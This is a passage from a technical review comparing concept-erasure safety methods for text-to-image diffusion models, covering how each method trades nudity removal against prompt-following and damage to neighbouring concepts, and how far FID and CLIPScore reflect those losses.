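UCE's average did not fall, mainly because UCE gained 15.8% on shape, the doubtful category. If the base model's shape score had been 0.38, UCE's average would have been about 1% below the base model's. ACE's average did not change, although its score fell 31% on 2D position and rose 9% on texture.

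GenEval's category scores show the same loss, but averaging them obscures it. UCE's scores for single objects, colours and counting all stayed within about 2% of the base model's, so its overall score fell by only 4.1% even though its two-object score fell by nearly a quarter. Among the nine methods that did not collapse, single-object scores changed by at most 3%, while two-object scores fell by 2% to 43%.

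### Where the two studies overlap

AdvUnlearn, RECE and MACE appear in both studies, so the results can be partly checked against each other. The AdvUnlearn results are close. Its GenEval score fell by 10% in one study and 11% in the other, and its T2I-CompBench++ score fell by 37% and 38%.

The large difference between the two benchmarks is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one team's images. Part of it comes from the prompts. Those in GenEval's colour category describe one object in one colour, and Komaei Koma and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn lost 8% there. T2I-CompBench++'s colour category tests attribute binding, and AdvUnlearn lost 52% on it. GenEval's average also includes single objects, where AdvUnlearn lost nothing. Counting is harder to explain, since the method lost 8% on one benchmark and 50% on the other, and the two tests differ in both their prompts and their scoring.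 Reporting a 10% loss of utility for AdvUnlearn means little without naming the test.

The two teams also found similar losses for RECE on T2I-CompBench++, at 5% and 7%, but their figures for MACE differed by a factor of two or more on both benchmarks. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that MACE lost 16% on GenEval and 17% on T2I-CompBench++, while Yousaf and colleagues found losses of 41% and 35%. Both teams found substantial damage, but its size is uncertain. They may well have tested different versions of MACE or used different settings.

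Even the base model scored differently in the two studies, with 36.9% on GenEval counting in one and 28.1% in the other. That 8.8-point gap is larger than DES's 5.6-point loss in the same category, so a method's score can safely be compared only with the base model's score from the same study.

### Safety and utility together

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which strong erasure tends to damage composition. Their figures fit this at the extremes. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff erased all the nudity but severely damaged the model, while SPM did almost no damage but erased only 59% of it.

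Between the extremes, how much a method erases is only loosely related to how much prompt-following it loses. Six variants erased nudity from all 200 prompts, and their losses on T2I-CompBench++ ranged from 2.8% to 83.7%. ResAlign-u had the 2.8% loss, and ACE erased 99.5% with no change in its average score. MACE and RACE erased less and lost more than either. FMN had the weakest erasure, 32%, but lost 22% on two-object prompts.

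The 200 prompts are a fairly easy safety test, however, because nobody designed them to get around a safety method. Yousaf and colleagues used four sets of adversarial prompts and a set of sexual prompts from I2P, and averaged the attack success rates over all five sets.

| Model | Average attack success rate | TIFA score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.6% | 76.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 |
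| STEREO | 2.5% | 69.9 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 60.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 60.1 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 73.9 |

RECE looks much less safe here than in the other study. It erased 97.5% of the nudity from ordinary prompts, but adversarial prompts succeeded 18.1% of the time on average, and the most effective set succeeded 36.1% of the time. SLD kept most of the model's abilities but gave very little protection. In the medium setting that Yousaf and colleagues used, it reduced the attack success rate by less than eight percentage points. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP did poorly on both measures.

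DES has the best combination of safety and prompt-following in this table. AdvUnlearn is only 0.6 points safer and lost almost three times as much on TIFA. But DES also lost a fifth of its score on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, so it may suit an application with short prompts better than one with detailed descriptions.

UCE and SPM, two of the three methods that best preserved the model's average in the larger study, were much more vulnerable to attack than DES. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, Yousaf and colleagues found that attacks succeeded an average of 24% of the time against UCE and 65% against SPM, compared with 0.5% against DES. They did not test ACE or ResAlign, which had the most promising results in the larger study, strong erasure with little damage, so the evidence for those two methods comes only from ordinary prompts.

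### An exception on the same base model

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) altered the same base model and found that its composition improved, with its GenEval score rising from 42.08% to 47.83%. The number of nude body parts that a detector found in the model's images fell from 646 to 15.

The method trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model generates several images for each prompt, a CLIP-like scorer rates how well each image fits the text, and training makes the better-rated images more likely. When the prompt is unsafe, the method first moves the vector representing the text in a "safe" direction, so the highest reward goes to a harmless version of the scene. For harmless prompts, the reward depends only on how well the image matches the prompt.

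Alignment therefore doesn't have to lower a structured score. But the training combined a safety objective with training to follow prompts, and the main runs used prompts in the style of GenEval. Training on similar prompts could have produced the gain and hidden a loss caused by the safety objective. Separating the two effects would require a model given the same training on harmless prompts but none on unsafe ones.

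### An old model with little left to lose

All the main results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already weak at composition before it was altered. This weakness is clearest in GenEval's position category, where Komaei Koma and colleagues give the base model a score of 0.033. The percentage changes in that category are all multiples of 1/13, so the base model probably got thirteen images right. SPM's gain of 7.7% would then be one more correct image, and UCE's loss of 38.5% would be five fewer. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

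A newer base model would leave more room to measure a loss. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, note that text-to-image models score above 80% on tasks with a single object but often below 50% on tasks with several. They also trained small diffusion models on synthetic scenes, withholding some combinations of familiar features. The models did best on new combinations of colours and objects, worse on counts and worst on spatial relations. Spatial relations are difficult even without safety training, which may help explain why scores on them had so little room to fall.

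The evidence still comes from the old model for practical reasons. *Forget-It-All* (2026), a paper on erasing several concepts at once, extended its method to SDXL, a larger model in the same family with two text encoders. The paper reports that most openly available erasure methods either do not support this design or perform very badly when adapted to it, and it uses UCE as the only reliable baseline. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a common testing framework for erasure methods, still lists support for SDXL as future work.

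Researchers now apply erasure to newer models, but they mostly report the usual coarse scores. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares methods on FLUX.1-dev, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses the faster FLUX.1 Schnell. Both judge general ability by FID and CLIPScore. *Keep It CALM* (2026) extends its safety tests to SDXL, FLUX.1 and two other recent models, and also measures harmless output with FID and a CLIP-based score. None of these models seems to have a comparison yet that matches the two on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The nearest is a small TIFA test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by Yousaf and colleagues, in which the existing method AlignGuard lost 3.2 points.

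Other results suggest that erasure can damage newer models too. On Stable Diffusion 3, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) found that two methods with nearly the same erasure rate, about 97%, differed by 9.67 points in average CLIP score. A loss that large should be noticeable even without a structured test.

Damage can also occur in models that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. In *Obliviate*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tried to remove Coca-Cola branding from one such model, Liquid, by directly adapting an existing erasure technique. The model's images deteriorated well before the branding disappeared. Their own method avoided this in the same example.

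Written words allow a more specific test. Newer models can draw legible text on a sign or a poster, and a program can check letter by letter whether the image contains the word the prompt asked for. In the 2026 paper *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues tried to stop models from writing offensive words. They counted how many characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the word in the image into the requested one.

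Researchers adapted AURA, a method for making language models less toxic, and also tested Safe-CLIP, apparently both on Stable Diffusion 3. For harmless words, the average number of wrong characters rose from 2.3 to 7.7 with AURA and to 8.9 with Safe-CLIP. For offensive words, it rose from 1.4 to 10.4 with AURA and to 9.3 with Safe-CLIP. The methods made offensive words harder to read partly by making the model worse at spelling in general, yet AURA's CLIP-based score for harmless images fell only from 91.70 to 91.48. These results show a before-and-after loss on a newer model, but they cover only spelling, not counts, colours or positions.

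Nearly all the structured results also concern the removal of nudity. When Yousaf and colleagues extended their comparison to violence, hate and other unsafe content, they measured utility with CLIPScore alone. Removing a broader category could do more damage because it overlaps with more ordinary scenes, or it could do less if the training changes the model differently. The two studies do not include the measurements needed to tell which is true.

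## Do the coarse scores miss the loss or understate it?

Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIPScore hid the damage that structured tests found. Readers can check this against their results, which list both scores alongside the structured test score for ten models: the base model, the eight existing methods, and SAGE, a method they designed to avoid the damage. Both coarse scores come from 10,000 images made from COCO captions.

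| Model | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | TIFA loss | CLIPScore loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | | |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| SLD | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 17.3% | 9.8% |
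| MACE | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 20.4% | 15.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 21.2% | 15.8% |

The last column and all the correlations and fitted lines in this section were calculated for this report from published tables. Neither research team reported them.

### CLIPScore ranks the models almost as TIFA does

Across the ten models, TIFA correlates at 0.97 with CLIPScore and at −0.84 with FID, for which lower is better. CLIPScore puts the models in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. The claim that coarse scores cannot detect the loss is therefore too strong, at least for CLIPScore.

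DES is the paper's main example of the illusion. Compared with the base model, it lost 4.7 points on TIFA, while its CLIPScore fell by only one point and its FID improved by one point. But the drop in CLIPScore is about what we would expect from the TIFA loss. A straight line fitted to the other nine models predicts a TIFA score of 72.2 at DES's CLIPScore of 25.5, and DES scored 71.6. FID was misleading, since the equivalent line for FID predicts a TIFA score of 74.6 and ranking by FID alone would put DES above the base model.

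CLIPScore understates most of the losses. In percentage terms, it fell less than TIFA for every altered model except SLD. For AdvUnlearn and MACE, it fell a little over half as much as TIFA.

FID badly misranks some methods. DES has a 5.6-point better FID than SLD, although SLD scores 2.3 points higher on TIFA. AdvUnlearn also has a slightly better FID than SLD, although it scores 10.8 points lower on TIFA.

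### How much the extreme models matter

Ten models is a small sample, and Yousaf and colleagues published no confidence intervals. Treating the models as a random sample would give 95% intervals of about 0.88 to 0.99 for CLIPScore and −0.46 to −0.96 for FID. But the models are not a random sample, and Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP are so similar that they hardly count as two observations.

Another reason to be wary of the Safe-CLIP row is that its CLIPScore is 22.3 here, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 25.73 elsewhere in the same paper, on version 1.5. The scores for DES and AdvUnlearn differ by less than 0.1 between the two versions.

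Komaei Koma and colleagues report results for a second set of models. Their FID also uses 10,000 COCO images, but they computed CLIPScore on harmless prompts from a benchmark called Six-CD, which they chose to test the model close to the erased concept of nudity. The table shows their CLIPScores multiplied by 100 to match the scale above.

| Model | Change on T2I-CompBench++ | FID | CLIPScore near the erased concept |
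|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 17.87 | 24.7 |
| UCE | +1.2% | 18.24 | 24.1 |
| SPM | +0.4% | 18.04 | 24.3 |
| ACE | 0.0% | 18.34 | 23.6 |
| ResAlign-u | −2.8% | 18.49 | 23.4 |
| FMN | −3.5% | 17.71 | 24.0 |
| RECE | −5.1% | 17.78 | 23.4 |
| ResAlign-s | −5.7% | 18.66 | 20.9 |
| Receler | −6.7% | 18.18 | 23.7 |
| EAP | −6.7% | 17.46 | 23.3 |
| SAFREE | −7.8% | 18.19 | 23.3 |
| ESD | −10.5% | 17.96 | 22.1 |
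| RACE | −14.9% | 19.10 | 22.0 |
| MACE | −16.6% | 18.82 | 22.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | −36.6% | 18.48 | 18.9 |
| SalUn | −48.2% | 22.97 | 20.1 |
| Scissorhands | −63.2% | 49.49 | 16.3 |
| EraseDiff | −83.7% | 73.11 | 14.0 |

Removing the most damaged models weakens the correlation with FID in both studies. The correlation with CLIPScore weakens less, though in the second study it also depends heavily on a few models.

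| Models included | Structured test | Correlation with CLIPScore | Correlation with FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | TIFA | 0.97 | −0.84 |
| Without Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP | TIFA | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Also without MACE | TIFA | 0.96 | −0.51 |
| All ten | GenEval | 0.88 | −0.85 |
| All eighteen | T2I-CompBench++ | 0.96 | −0.87 |
| Without SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff | T2I-CompBench++ | 0.85 | −0.39 |
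| Also without AdvUnlearn | T2I-CompBench++ | 0.62 | −0.47 |

The GenEval row suggests that TIFA flatters CLIPScore somewhat, perhaps because many of TIFA's prompts, unlike GenEval's, are COCO captions.

### Which losses CLIPScore follows

CLIPScore probably tracks TIFA, despite CLIP's weakness on colours and positions, because the damaged models fail in several ways at once. For example, AdvUnlearn also leaves objects out, which CLIP does detect.

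TIFA's category scores partly support this. Across the ten models, CLIPScore has a correlation of 0.98 with the score for objects, 0.79 with colour and 0.58 with counting. Without AdvUnlearn, the counting correlation rises to 0.83. AdvUnlearn's CLIPScore is 1.6 points higher than Safe-CLIP's, but it scores 44.5% on counting questions, compared with 56.6% for Safe-CLIP. The correlation for spatial relations is 0.93, which fits less well, perhaps because a question about where an object is also fails when the object is absent.

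None of the ten models lost only counting or attribute binding while keeping every object in place, so they cannot show whether CLIPScore would miss such a loss.

Yousaf and colleagues also averaged DES's CLIPScore on the TIFA prompts by category. Every category came out near 0.30, including food, where TIFA fell by 13 points. They take this to mean that CLIPScore missed the collapse on food. But these scores are all from after alignment, and without the base model's scores we cannot tell how far each one fell. If the relationship across models also held within categories, a 13-point TIFA loss would go with a CLIPScore loss of about 0.03, so food would have started near 0.33. A prompt about food also usually mentions other objects, so its image probably counts towards several averages, which blurs the differences between categories.

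CLIPScore also has trouble separating models that are close together. Two partial versions of SAGE both score 26.2 on CLIPScore but differ by 1.5 points on TIFA. The full version scores higher on CLIPScore, at 26.4, but lower on TIFA than the better partial version.

### Blindness, a narrow scale, or easy prompts

A real loss could go unnoticed for three reasons. The score may not measure the error at all. It may measure the error, but on so narrow a scale that the change looks negligible. Or the test prompts may include little that the damaged model gets wrong.

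#### FID is close to blind until a model collapses

Among the models in the second study, excluding the three that collapsed, FID ranges from 17.46 to 19.10 and is a poor guide to composition. AdvUnlearn and ResAlign-u have almost identical FIDs, 18.48 and 18.49, but AdvUnlearn lost 37% on T2I-CompBench++ and ResAlign-u lost 3%. EAP, FMN and RECE all had better FIDs than the base model but worse composition.

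The size of an FID change also depends on who measures it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* and reported that it raised FID by 2.6 points. Yousaf and colleagues found a rise of 3.4, and Komaei Koma and colleagues a rise of 0.6. All three teams used 10,000 COCO prompts. For MACE, the two later teams found rises of 7.6 and 1.0, respectively. Because the measurements differ this much, an FID change of a point or two is weak evidence that a model was or wasn't damaged.

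#### CLIPScore moves, but readers dismiss the movement

The narrow scale explains most of what happened with CLIPScore. DES's one-point loss is too large to be noise. Even if scores vary by 4 or 5 points from image to image, as they did for the synthetic roadworks pictures discussed earlier, the difference between two averages over 10,000 images has a standard error below 0.1.

A CLIPScore point is also a larger part of the usable range than it appears. Even EraseDiff, the most damaged model, scored 14.0, compared with 24.7 for the base model, so about 11 points separated the base model from a useless one on those prompts. If the range is similar on COCO captions, DES lost roughly a tenth of it.

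*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that CLIP similarity changes little when a description is wrong. It compared about 22,000 images with their real captions and with corrupted versions, and corruption lowered the median similarity from 30.3 to 29.4 on the scale used here. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of cases the altered part was past CLIP's input limit, so it could not affect the score. Even among the other cases, fewer than half lost 0.8 points or more. An error in a ten-word caption may well lower similarity more than one in a 150-word caption, so this is only a rough guide to COCO prompts.

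Researchers have nevertheless treated changes of this size as unimportant. Ahn and Jung describe DES's FID and CLIPScore as "comparable" to the original models'. Yousaf and colleagues say that DES "largely maintains" its CLIPScore, but they call a smaller change, from 25.5 to 26.2, an improvement when part of their own method produces it.

AdvUnlearn is a clearer case. Zhang and colleagues reported CLIPScores equivalent to 31.1 for the base model, 29.0 for AdvUnlearn and 28.7 for SalUn. Citing AdvUnlearn's better FID and CLIPScore, they concluded that it, unlike SalUn, had not substantially reduced utility. The FIDs are far apart, at 19.34 for AdvUnlearn and 33.62 for SalUn. But AdvUnlearn had lost 2.1 CLIPScore points and SalUn 2.4, so the two were already close on that measure. Komaei Koma and colleagues later found that both had lost more than a third of their composition score.

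Rounding to two decimal places can hide a difference of almost a full point on the 100-point scale. In the T2I-CompBench++ results of Yousaf and colleagues, DES and the base model both score 0.31 in the CLIP-based category.

In one case outside alignment, a coarse score may have missed a loss entirely. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias, followed image models through five rounds of edits. Human quality ratings fell by 44%, while average CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale. Because the score rose, reading it more carefully would not have revealed the decline. However, the ratings measured perceived quality and did not check separate constraints, so the result does not carry over directly to counts and colours.

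#### The choice of prompts matters, but the evidence is thin

AdvUnlearn's CLIPScore fell by 7% on COCO captions in its developers' test and by 10% in the test by Yousaf and colleagues. It fell by 23% on the harmless prompts close to nudity. CLIPScore therefore showed two to three times as much damage on prompts closer to what the method had erased.

The way Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn makes this plausible. To protect ordinary abilities, they penalized changes on 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" plus an object from COCO or ImageNet, another large image collection. They had a language model remove any prompt related to the concept being erased. Adversarial training without this protection had raised FID from 16.70 to 26.48. Adding the protection and moving the training to the text encoder brought FID down to 19.34. COCO captions therefore test the model near the protected prompts,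 which exclude those closest to nudity.

MACE does not show the same pattern. Its CLIPScore fell by 10% on COCO captions in one study and by 8% near the erased concept in the other. The two teams' results for MACE generally disagree, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Prompts near nudity also differ from prompts with many constraints, for which the evidence is even weaker. COCO captions may hide a loss because they contain too few counts and colours. Showing this would require comparing the base and aligned models' CLIPScores on both COCO captions and constraint-heavy prompts, using the same version of CLIP. Neither study reports that comparison.

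Among newer erasure papers, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) takes a higher CLIPScore to mean that the image "faithfully reflects" the prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* judges general ability by CLIPScore on 200 COCO captions. A sample of that size can reveal a collapse, but scores vary by 4 or 5 points between images, so a one-point loss would be only about two standard errors in a test that treats the two models' images as independent. Comparing the models caption by caption would be more sensitive.

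## Damage to concepts close to the erased one, and whether it is avoidable

A model that has lost the concept "cat" should still draw a tiger, which is a neighbouring concept, or one close in meaning to the erased one. Tigers appear in few everyday captions, so a model could lose the ability to draw them with little effect on its average score on COCO. Several teams have therefore written prompts about the neighbours of an erased concept. Most of these experiments remove ordinary objects such as cups and horses. The losses on ordinary prompts described so far, however, mostly followed the removal of nudity.

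### Accuracy on objects the model should keep

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation from 79 kinds of object in COCO. Each object has 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", which combine it with up to one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gives 5,056 prompts in all. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt, using the same random seeds before and after erasure. They used CLIP and three question-answering models to judge whether each image matched its prompt.

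If the erased concept is "cup", the model should still follow prompts about any other object. The base model succeeded on about 92% of such prompts. After erasure, accuracy as judged by CLIP was between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE), and the other three judges gave figures within three points of CLIP's. Repeating the test with four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 gave almost the same figures.

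Erasing an object did more damage to objects closer to it. Removing "cup" cut accuracy on "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Removing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

The size of the average loss is hard to reconcile with other results. Most of the objects the model should keep are unrelated to the erased one, as giraffes are to cups, yet accuracy still fell by 25 points or more. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that SPM hardly changed average composition when it removed nudity, and in the two benchmarks described below, UCE did little harm even to closely related concepts. The base model's 92% accuracy is also surprisingly high for Stable Diffusion 1.4, since the prompts include unusual objects such as a large green rubber giraffe. The evidence that erasure does more damage to closer objects is stronger than the evidence for a loss of this size.

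#### Attributes that move to another object

Saha and colleagues also measured attribute leakage, in which an attribute meant for the erased object appears on a different one. Each prompt gives the erased object an attribute and then names an object to keep. If the erased object is a couch, the prompt might ask for a blue couch and a potted plant, and the judges check whether the image contains a blue potted plant.

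In the CLIP evaluation, the attribute appeared on the wrong object in 35% of the base model's images. After erasure, the figure rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). The question-answering models gave similar results.

A likely reason is that the altered model still receives the word "blue" but no longer has a couch to apply it to. In one example, after "bench" was removed, the network's attention for the word "wooden" moved to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. This is a failure of attribute binding, but every prompt in the test names the erased object, so the results don't show whether colours are also applied to the wrong objects when a prompt is unrelated to the erased one.

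Size leaked more than colour or material, but it is the hardest of the three to judge, because a doughnut may look large only because the couch beside it is gone and the doughnut now fills the picture.

### EraseBench and four kinds of relationship

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) grouped more than 100 concepts for a benchmark called EraseBench. The groups cover visually similar objects (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and things people often mention together (sun and moon). The researchers first discarded any concept that models already struggled to draw. A language model then wrote more than ten prompts for each remaining concept, and each image model generated ten images per prompt.

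The table shows how often CLIP recognised the related concepts that the model should have kept.

| Model | Similar objects | Similar artists | Things mentioned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

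Artists' styles suffered most among these three groups. Among members of the same category, Receler's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. UCE lost very little, but it also erased least. In the group of similar objects, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 42% of UCE's images, compared with 8% for Receler and 9% for AdvUnlearn.

Gecko, a structured test that scores each image using questions about its content, much as TIFA does, showed smaller losses. On prompts about concepts to keep, the base model averaged 77.6, UCE 74.3, AdvUnlearn 68.6 and MACE 67.9. The losses were smaller partly because many of the questions concern the rest of the scene. After MACE erased "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced some of the scenery but no tiger, and the image still earned points. On questions about whether a visually similar object was present, MACE fell from 89.0% to 67.1%.

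After UCE erased a concept, images of related concepts often still matched the prompt but looked worse, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown almost no harm. When UCE erased "cat", a model trained on human ratings rated how free of visible flaws the images of related concepts were, and the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images from the base model and UCE. They preferred the base model's images for quality and lack of distortion, but were closer to neutral on which image fitted the text better.

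A smaller experiment supports the link between closeness and damage. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank concepts by how close they are to the erased concept, "Formula 1 car". Images of closer concepts tended to change more after erasure, whichever language model and erasure method they used. However, the experiment used only 30 images per concept and measured how much the images changed, not whether they still showed the requested objects.

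### An argument that some damage is unavoidable

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that no method can completely avoid this damage, because it follows from how the model represents concepts. The experiments above could also mean only that existing methods are poorly designed.

They describe each prompt by a vector taken from one cross-attention layer of the denoising network halfway through generation. The region of "horse" consists of the vectors of all prompts that produce a horse, plus a margin of radius $\rho$ around each. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of this region that other concepts also occupy:

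$$\kappa = \frac{\text{volume of the target's region shared with other concepts}}{\text{volume of the target's region}}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 when the target shares none of its region with its neighbours and 1 when it shares all of it. Nobody can compute the volumes of these regions directly in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept by counting how many of the target's vectors lay close to at least one vector of a neighbour. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimates were 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

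Their theorem sets a lower limit on the side effects of erasure:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the altered model still draws the erased concept, and $\gamma$ is the average distance that the alteration moves the vectors of prompts about other concepts. The constant $L$ is defined so that moving a vector by a distance $d$ changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most $Ld$.

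The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt that always produced a horse may now do so with probability $\varepsilon$ at most. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the prompt's vector must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Some prompts about ponies or donkeys have vectors inside the horse region. The proof assumes that these vectors move at least as far as those of the horse prompts.
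3. If a share $\kappa$ of all prompts about other concepts lies in that overlap, the average movement over those prompts is at least $\kappa$ times the distance from the first step.

Suppose we want to erase "horse" and accept a remaining probability of 5%. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at 0.174, so each horse prompt must move by at least $0.95/0.174 = 5.46$. Multiplying by 0.81 gives a lower limit of 4.4 for the average movement of other prompts. For "castle", the same calculation gives 1.5. The limit is zero only if the concepts do not overlap or the method leaves the target in place, so the theorem rules out perfect erasure without side effects.

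A method called TRUST moved horse prompts by 15.8 on average when it erased "horse". It moved prompts about ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and prompts about castles and cars by 3.1.

### How much the assumptions carry

Wang and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first, smoothness, is that a finite $L$ exists and applies both between prompts and between the base and altered models. The second, minimum displacement, is that successful erasure moves every vector in the target's region by at least some fixed distance. For prompts that always produced the target, the first step of the proof derives this distance from smoothness, so the argument for those prompts relies mainly on smoothness.

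Wang and colleagues tested smoothness in the base model by changing the wording of hundreds of prompts. In these tests, the probability of drawing the concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. However, their proof compares the same prompt in two different models, and altering a model could change the image through another part of the network while barely affecting the measured layer. They acknowledge this and define $L$ broadly enough to include such effects, but they did not test for them when measuring $L$.

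In the paper's own experiments, SEOT, a method that adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, removed the target from 83% of images but caused no measurable movement in the layer used to compare how far other methods had moved neighbouring concepts. For the theorem to hold at that layer, $L$ would have to be very large, which would make the lower limit close to zero. More simply, a filter that blocks finished pictures of horses removes horses without moving any vector in the network.

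The second step also requires that neighbours in the shared region move as far as the target does. Wang and colleagues justify this by continuity. However, the altered network still receives the prompt, so it could respond differently to "horse" and "donkey" even if the base network gave them nearly identical vectors. A method that did this reliably could avoid the trade-off, but the argument excludes such a method by assuming that neighbours must move together.

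The third step has a larger problem. By definition, $\kappa$ is the share of the horse region that other concepts occupy, but the average in the theorem depends on the share of prompts about other concepts that fall inside the horse region. The proof explicitly assumes that this second share is at least $\kappa$, though it could be far smaller.

In the main experiments, the classifier distinguishes 65 concepts, and "horse" has seven neighbours. If every prompt about those seven fell in the horse region and no other prompts did, they would cover 7 of the 64 other concepts, or 11% instead of 81%. The lower limit in the example would then fall from 4.4 to 0.6, and adding more unrelated concepts would reduce it further. The theorem is therefore more plausible as a claim about neighbours alone, and it gives no good reason to expect harm to unrelated prompts.

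The constant $L$ also limits how much a given movement of a concept's vector can change an image, but it does not guarantee any change. A donkey's vector could move a long way while the model kept drawing donkeys, so experiments are needed to find out whether pictures of neighbouring concepts get worse.

### What thirteen methods did to neighbours

Wang and colleagues erased dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with thirteen methods. A CLIP classifier labelled each image. Their neighbour preservation score is the classifier's accuracy on each neighbouring concept after erasure as a percentage of its accuracy before, averaged over the neighbours, so 100 means no loss. They calculated the same score for unrelated objects such as cacti and jellyfish.

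The table gives averages over the five concepts, except that SAeUron's averages exclude castle. "Target removed" is the share of images without the target when the prompt named it.

| Method | Target removed | Neighbours kept | Unrelated objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4 | 95.8 |
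| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method averaged both above 90% for removing the target and above 80 out of 100 for keeping neighbouring concepts. At the extremes, STEREO scored only 18.0 for keeping neighbours, while SEOT scored 85.1 but erased the target less thoroughly. The difference in erasure was clearest on prompts that hinted at the target without naming it, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. These prompts still produced the target 24.5% of the time with SEOT and 3.5% with STEREO.

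STEREO damaged neighbouring concepts far more than strong erasure required. CPE, which adds small trained gates to the attention layers and explicitly protects other concepts, removed the target slightly less often than STEREO's reported 99.8% but preserved four times as much of the neighbouring concepts. TRUST, which retrains only the parts of the network most associated with the target, also did well on both measures. There may still be a limit to how well any method can erase a concept while preserving its neighbours.

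Most methods preserved unrelated objects, with twelve of the thirteen scoring above 85 on them. This makes the much larger losses found by Saha and colleagues harder to explain, but the test checked only whether the right object appeared. AdvUnlearn scored 99.4 on this test, yet lost about half its attribute-binding score in the experiments on removing nudity.

### Does overlap predict the damage?

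If the theorem describes the cause correctly, concepts with more overlap should be harder to erase without damaging their neighbours. As predicted, STEREO's neighbour score fell as $\kappa$ rose, from 32.0 for castle to 27.6 for cat, 14.7 for horse, 13.8 for bear and 1.8 for dog. AdvUnlearn's scores fell in the same order, from 83.1 to 63.1. ESD's scores did not follow this order. Its best score was 93.5, for dog, though it also left the dog in a quarter of the images.

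The result for dog is harder to interpret because the neighbours tested were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A method that removes every dog has to remove labradors too, so STEREO's score of 1.8 partly reflects successful erasure. EraseBench treats "kitten" as a synonym that should disappear along with "cat", while Wang and colleagues count it as a neighbour to keep.

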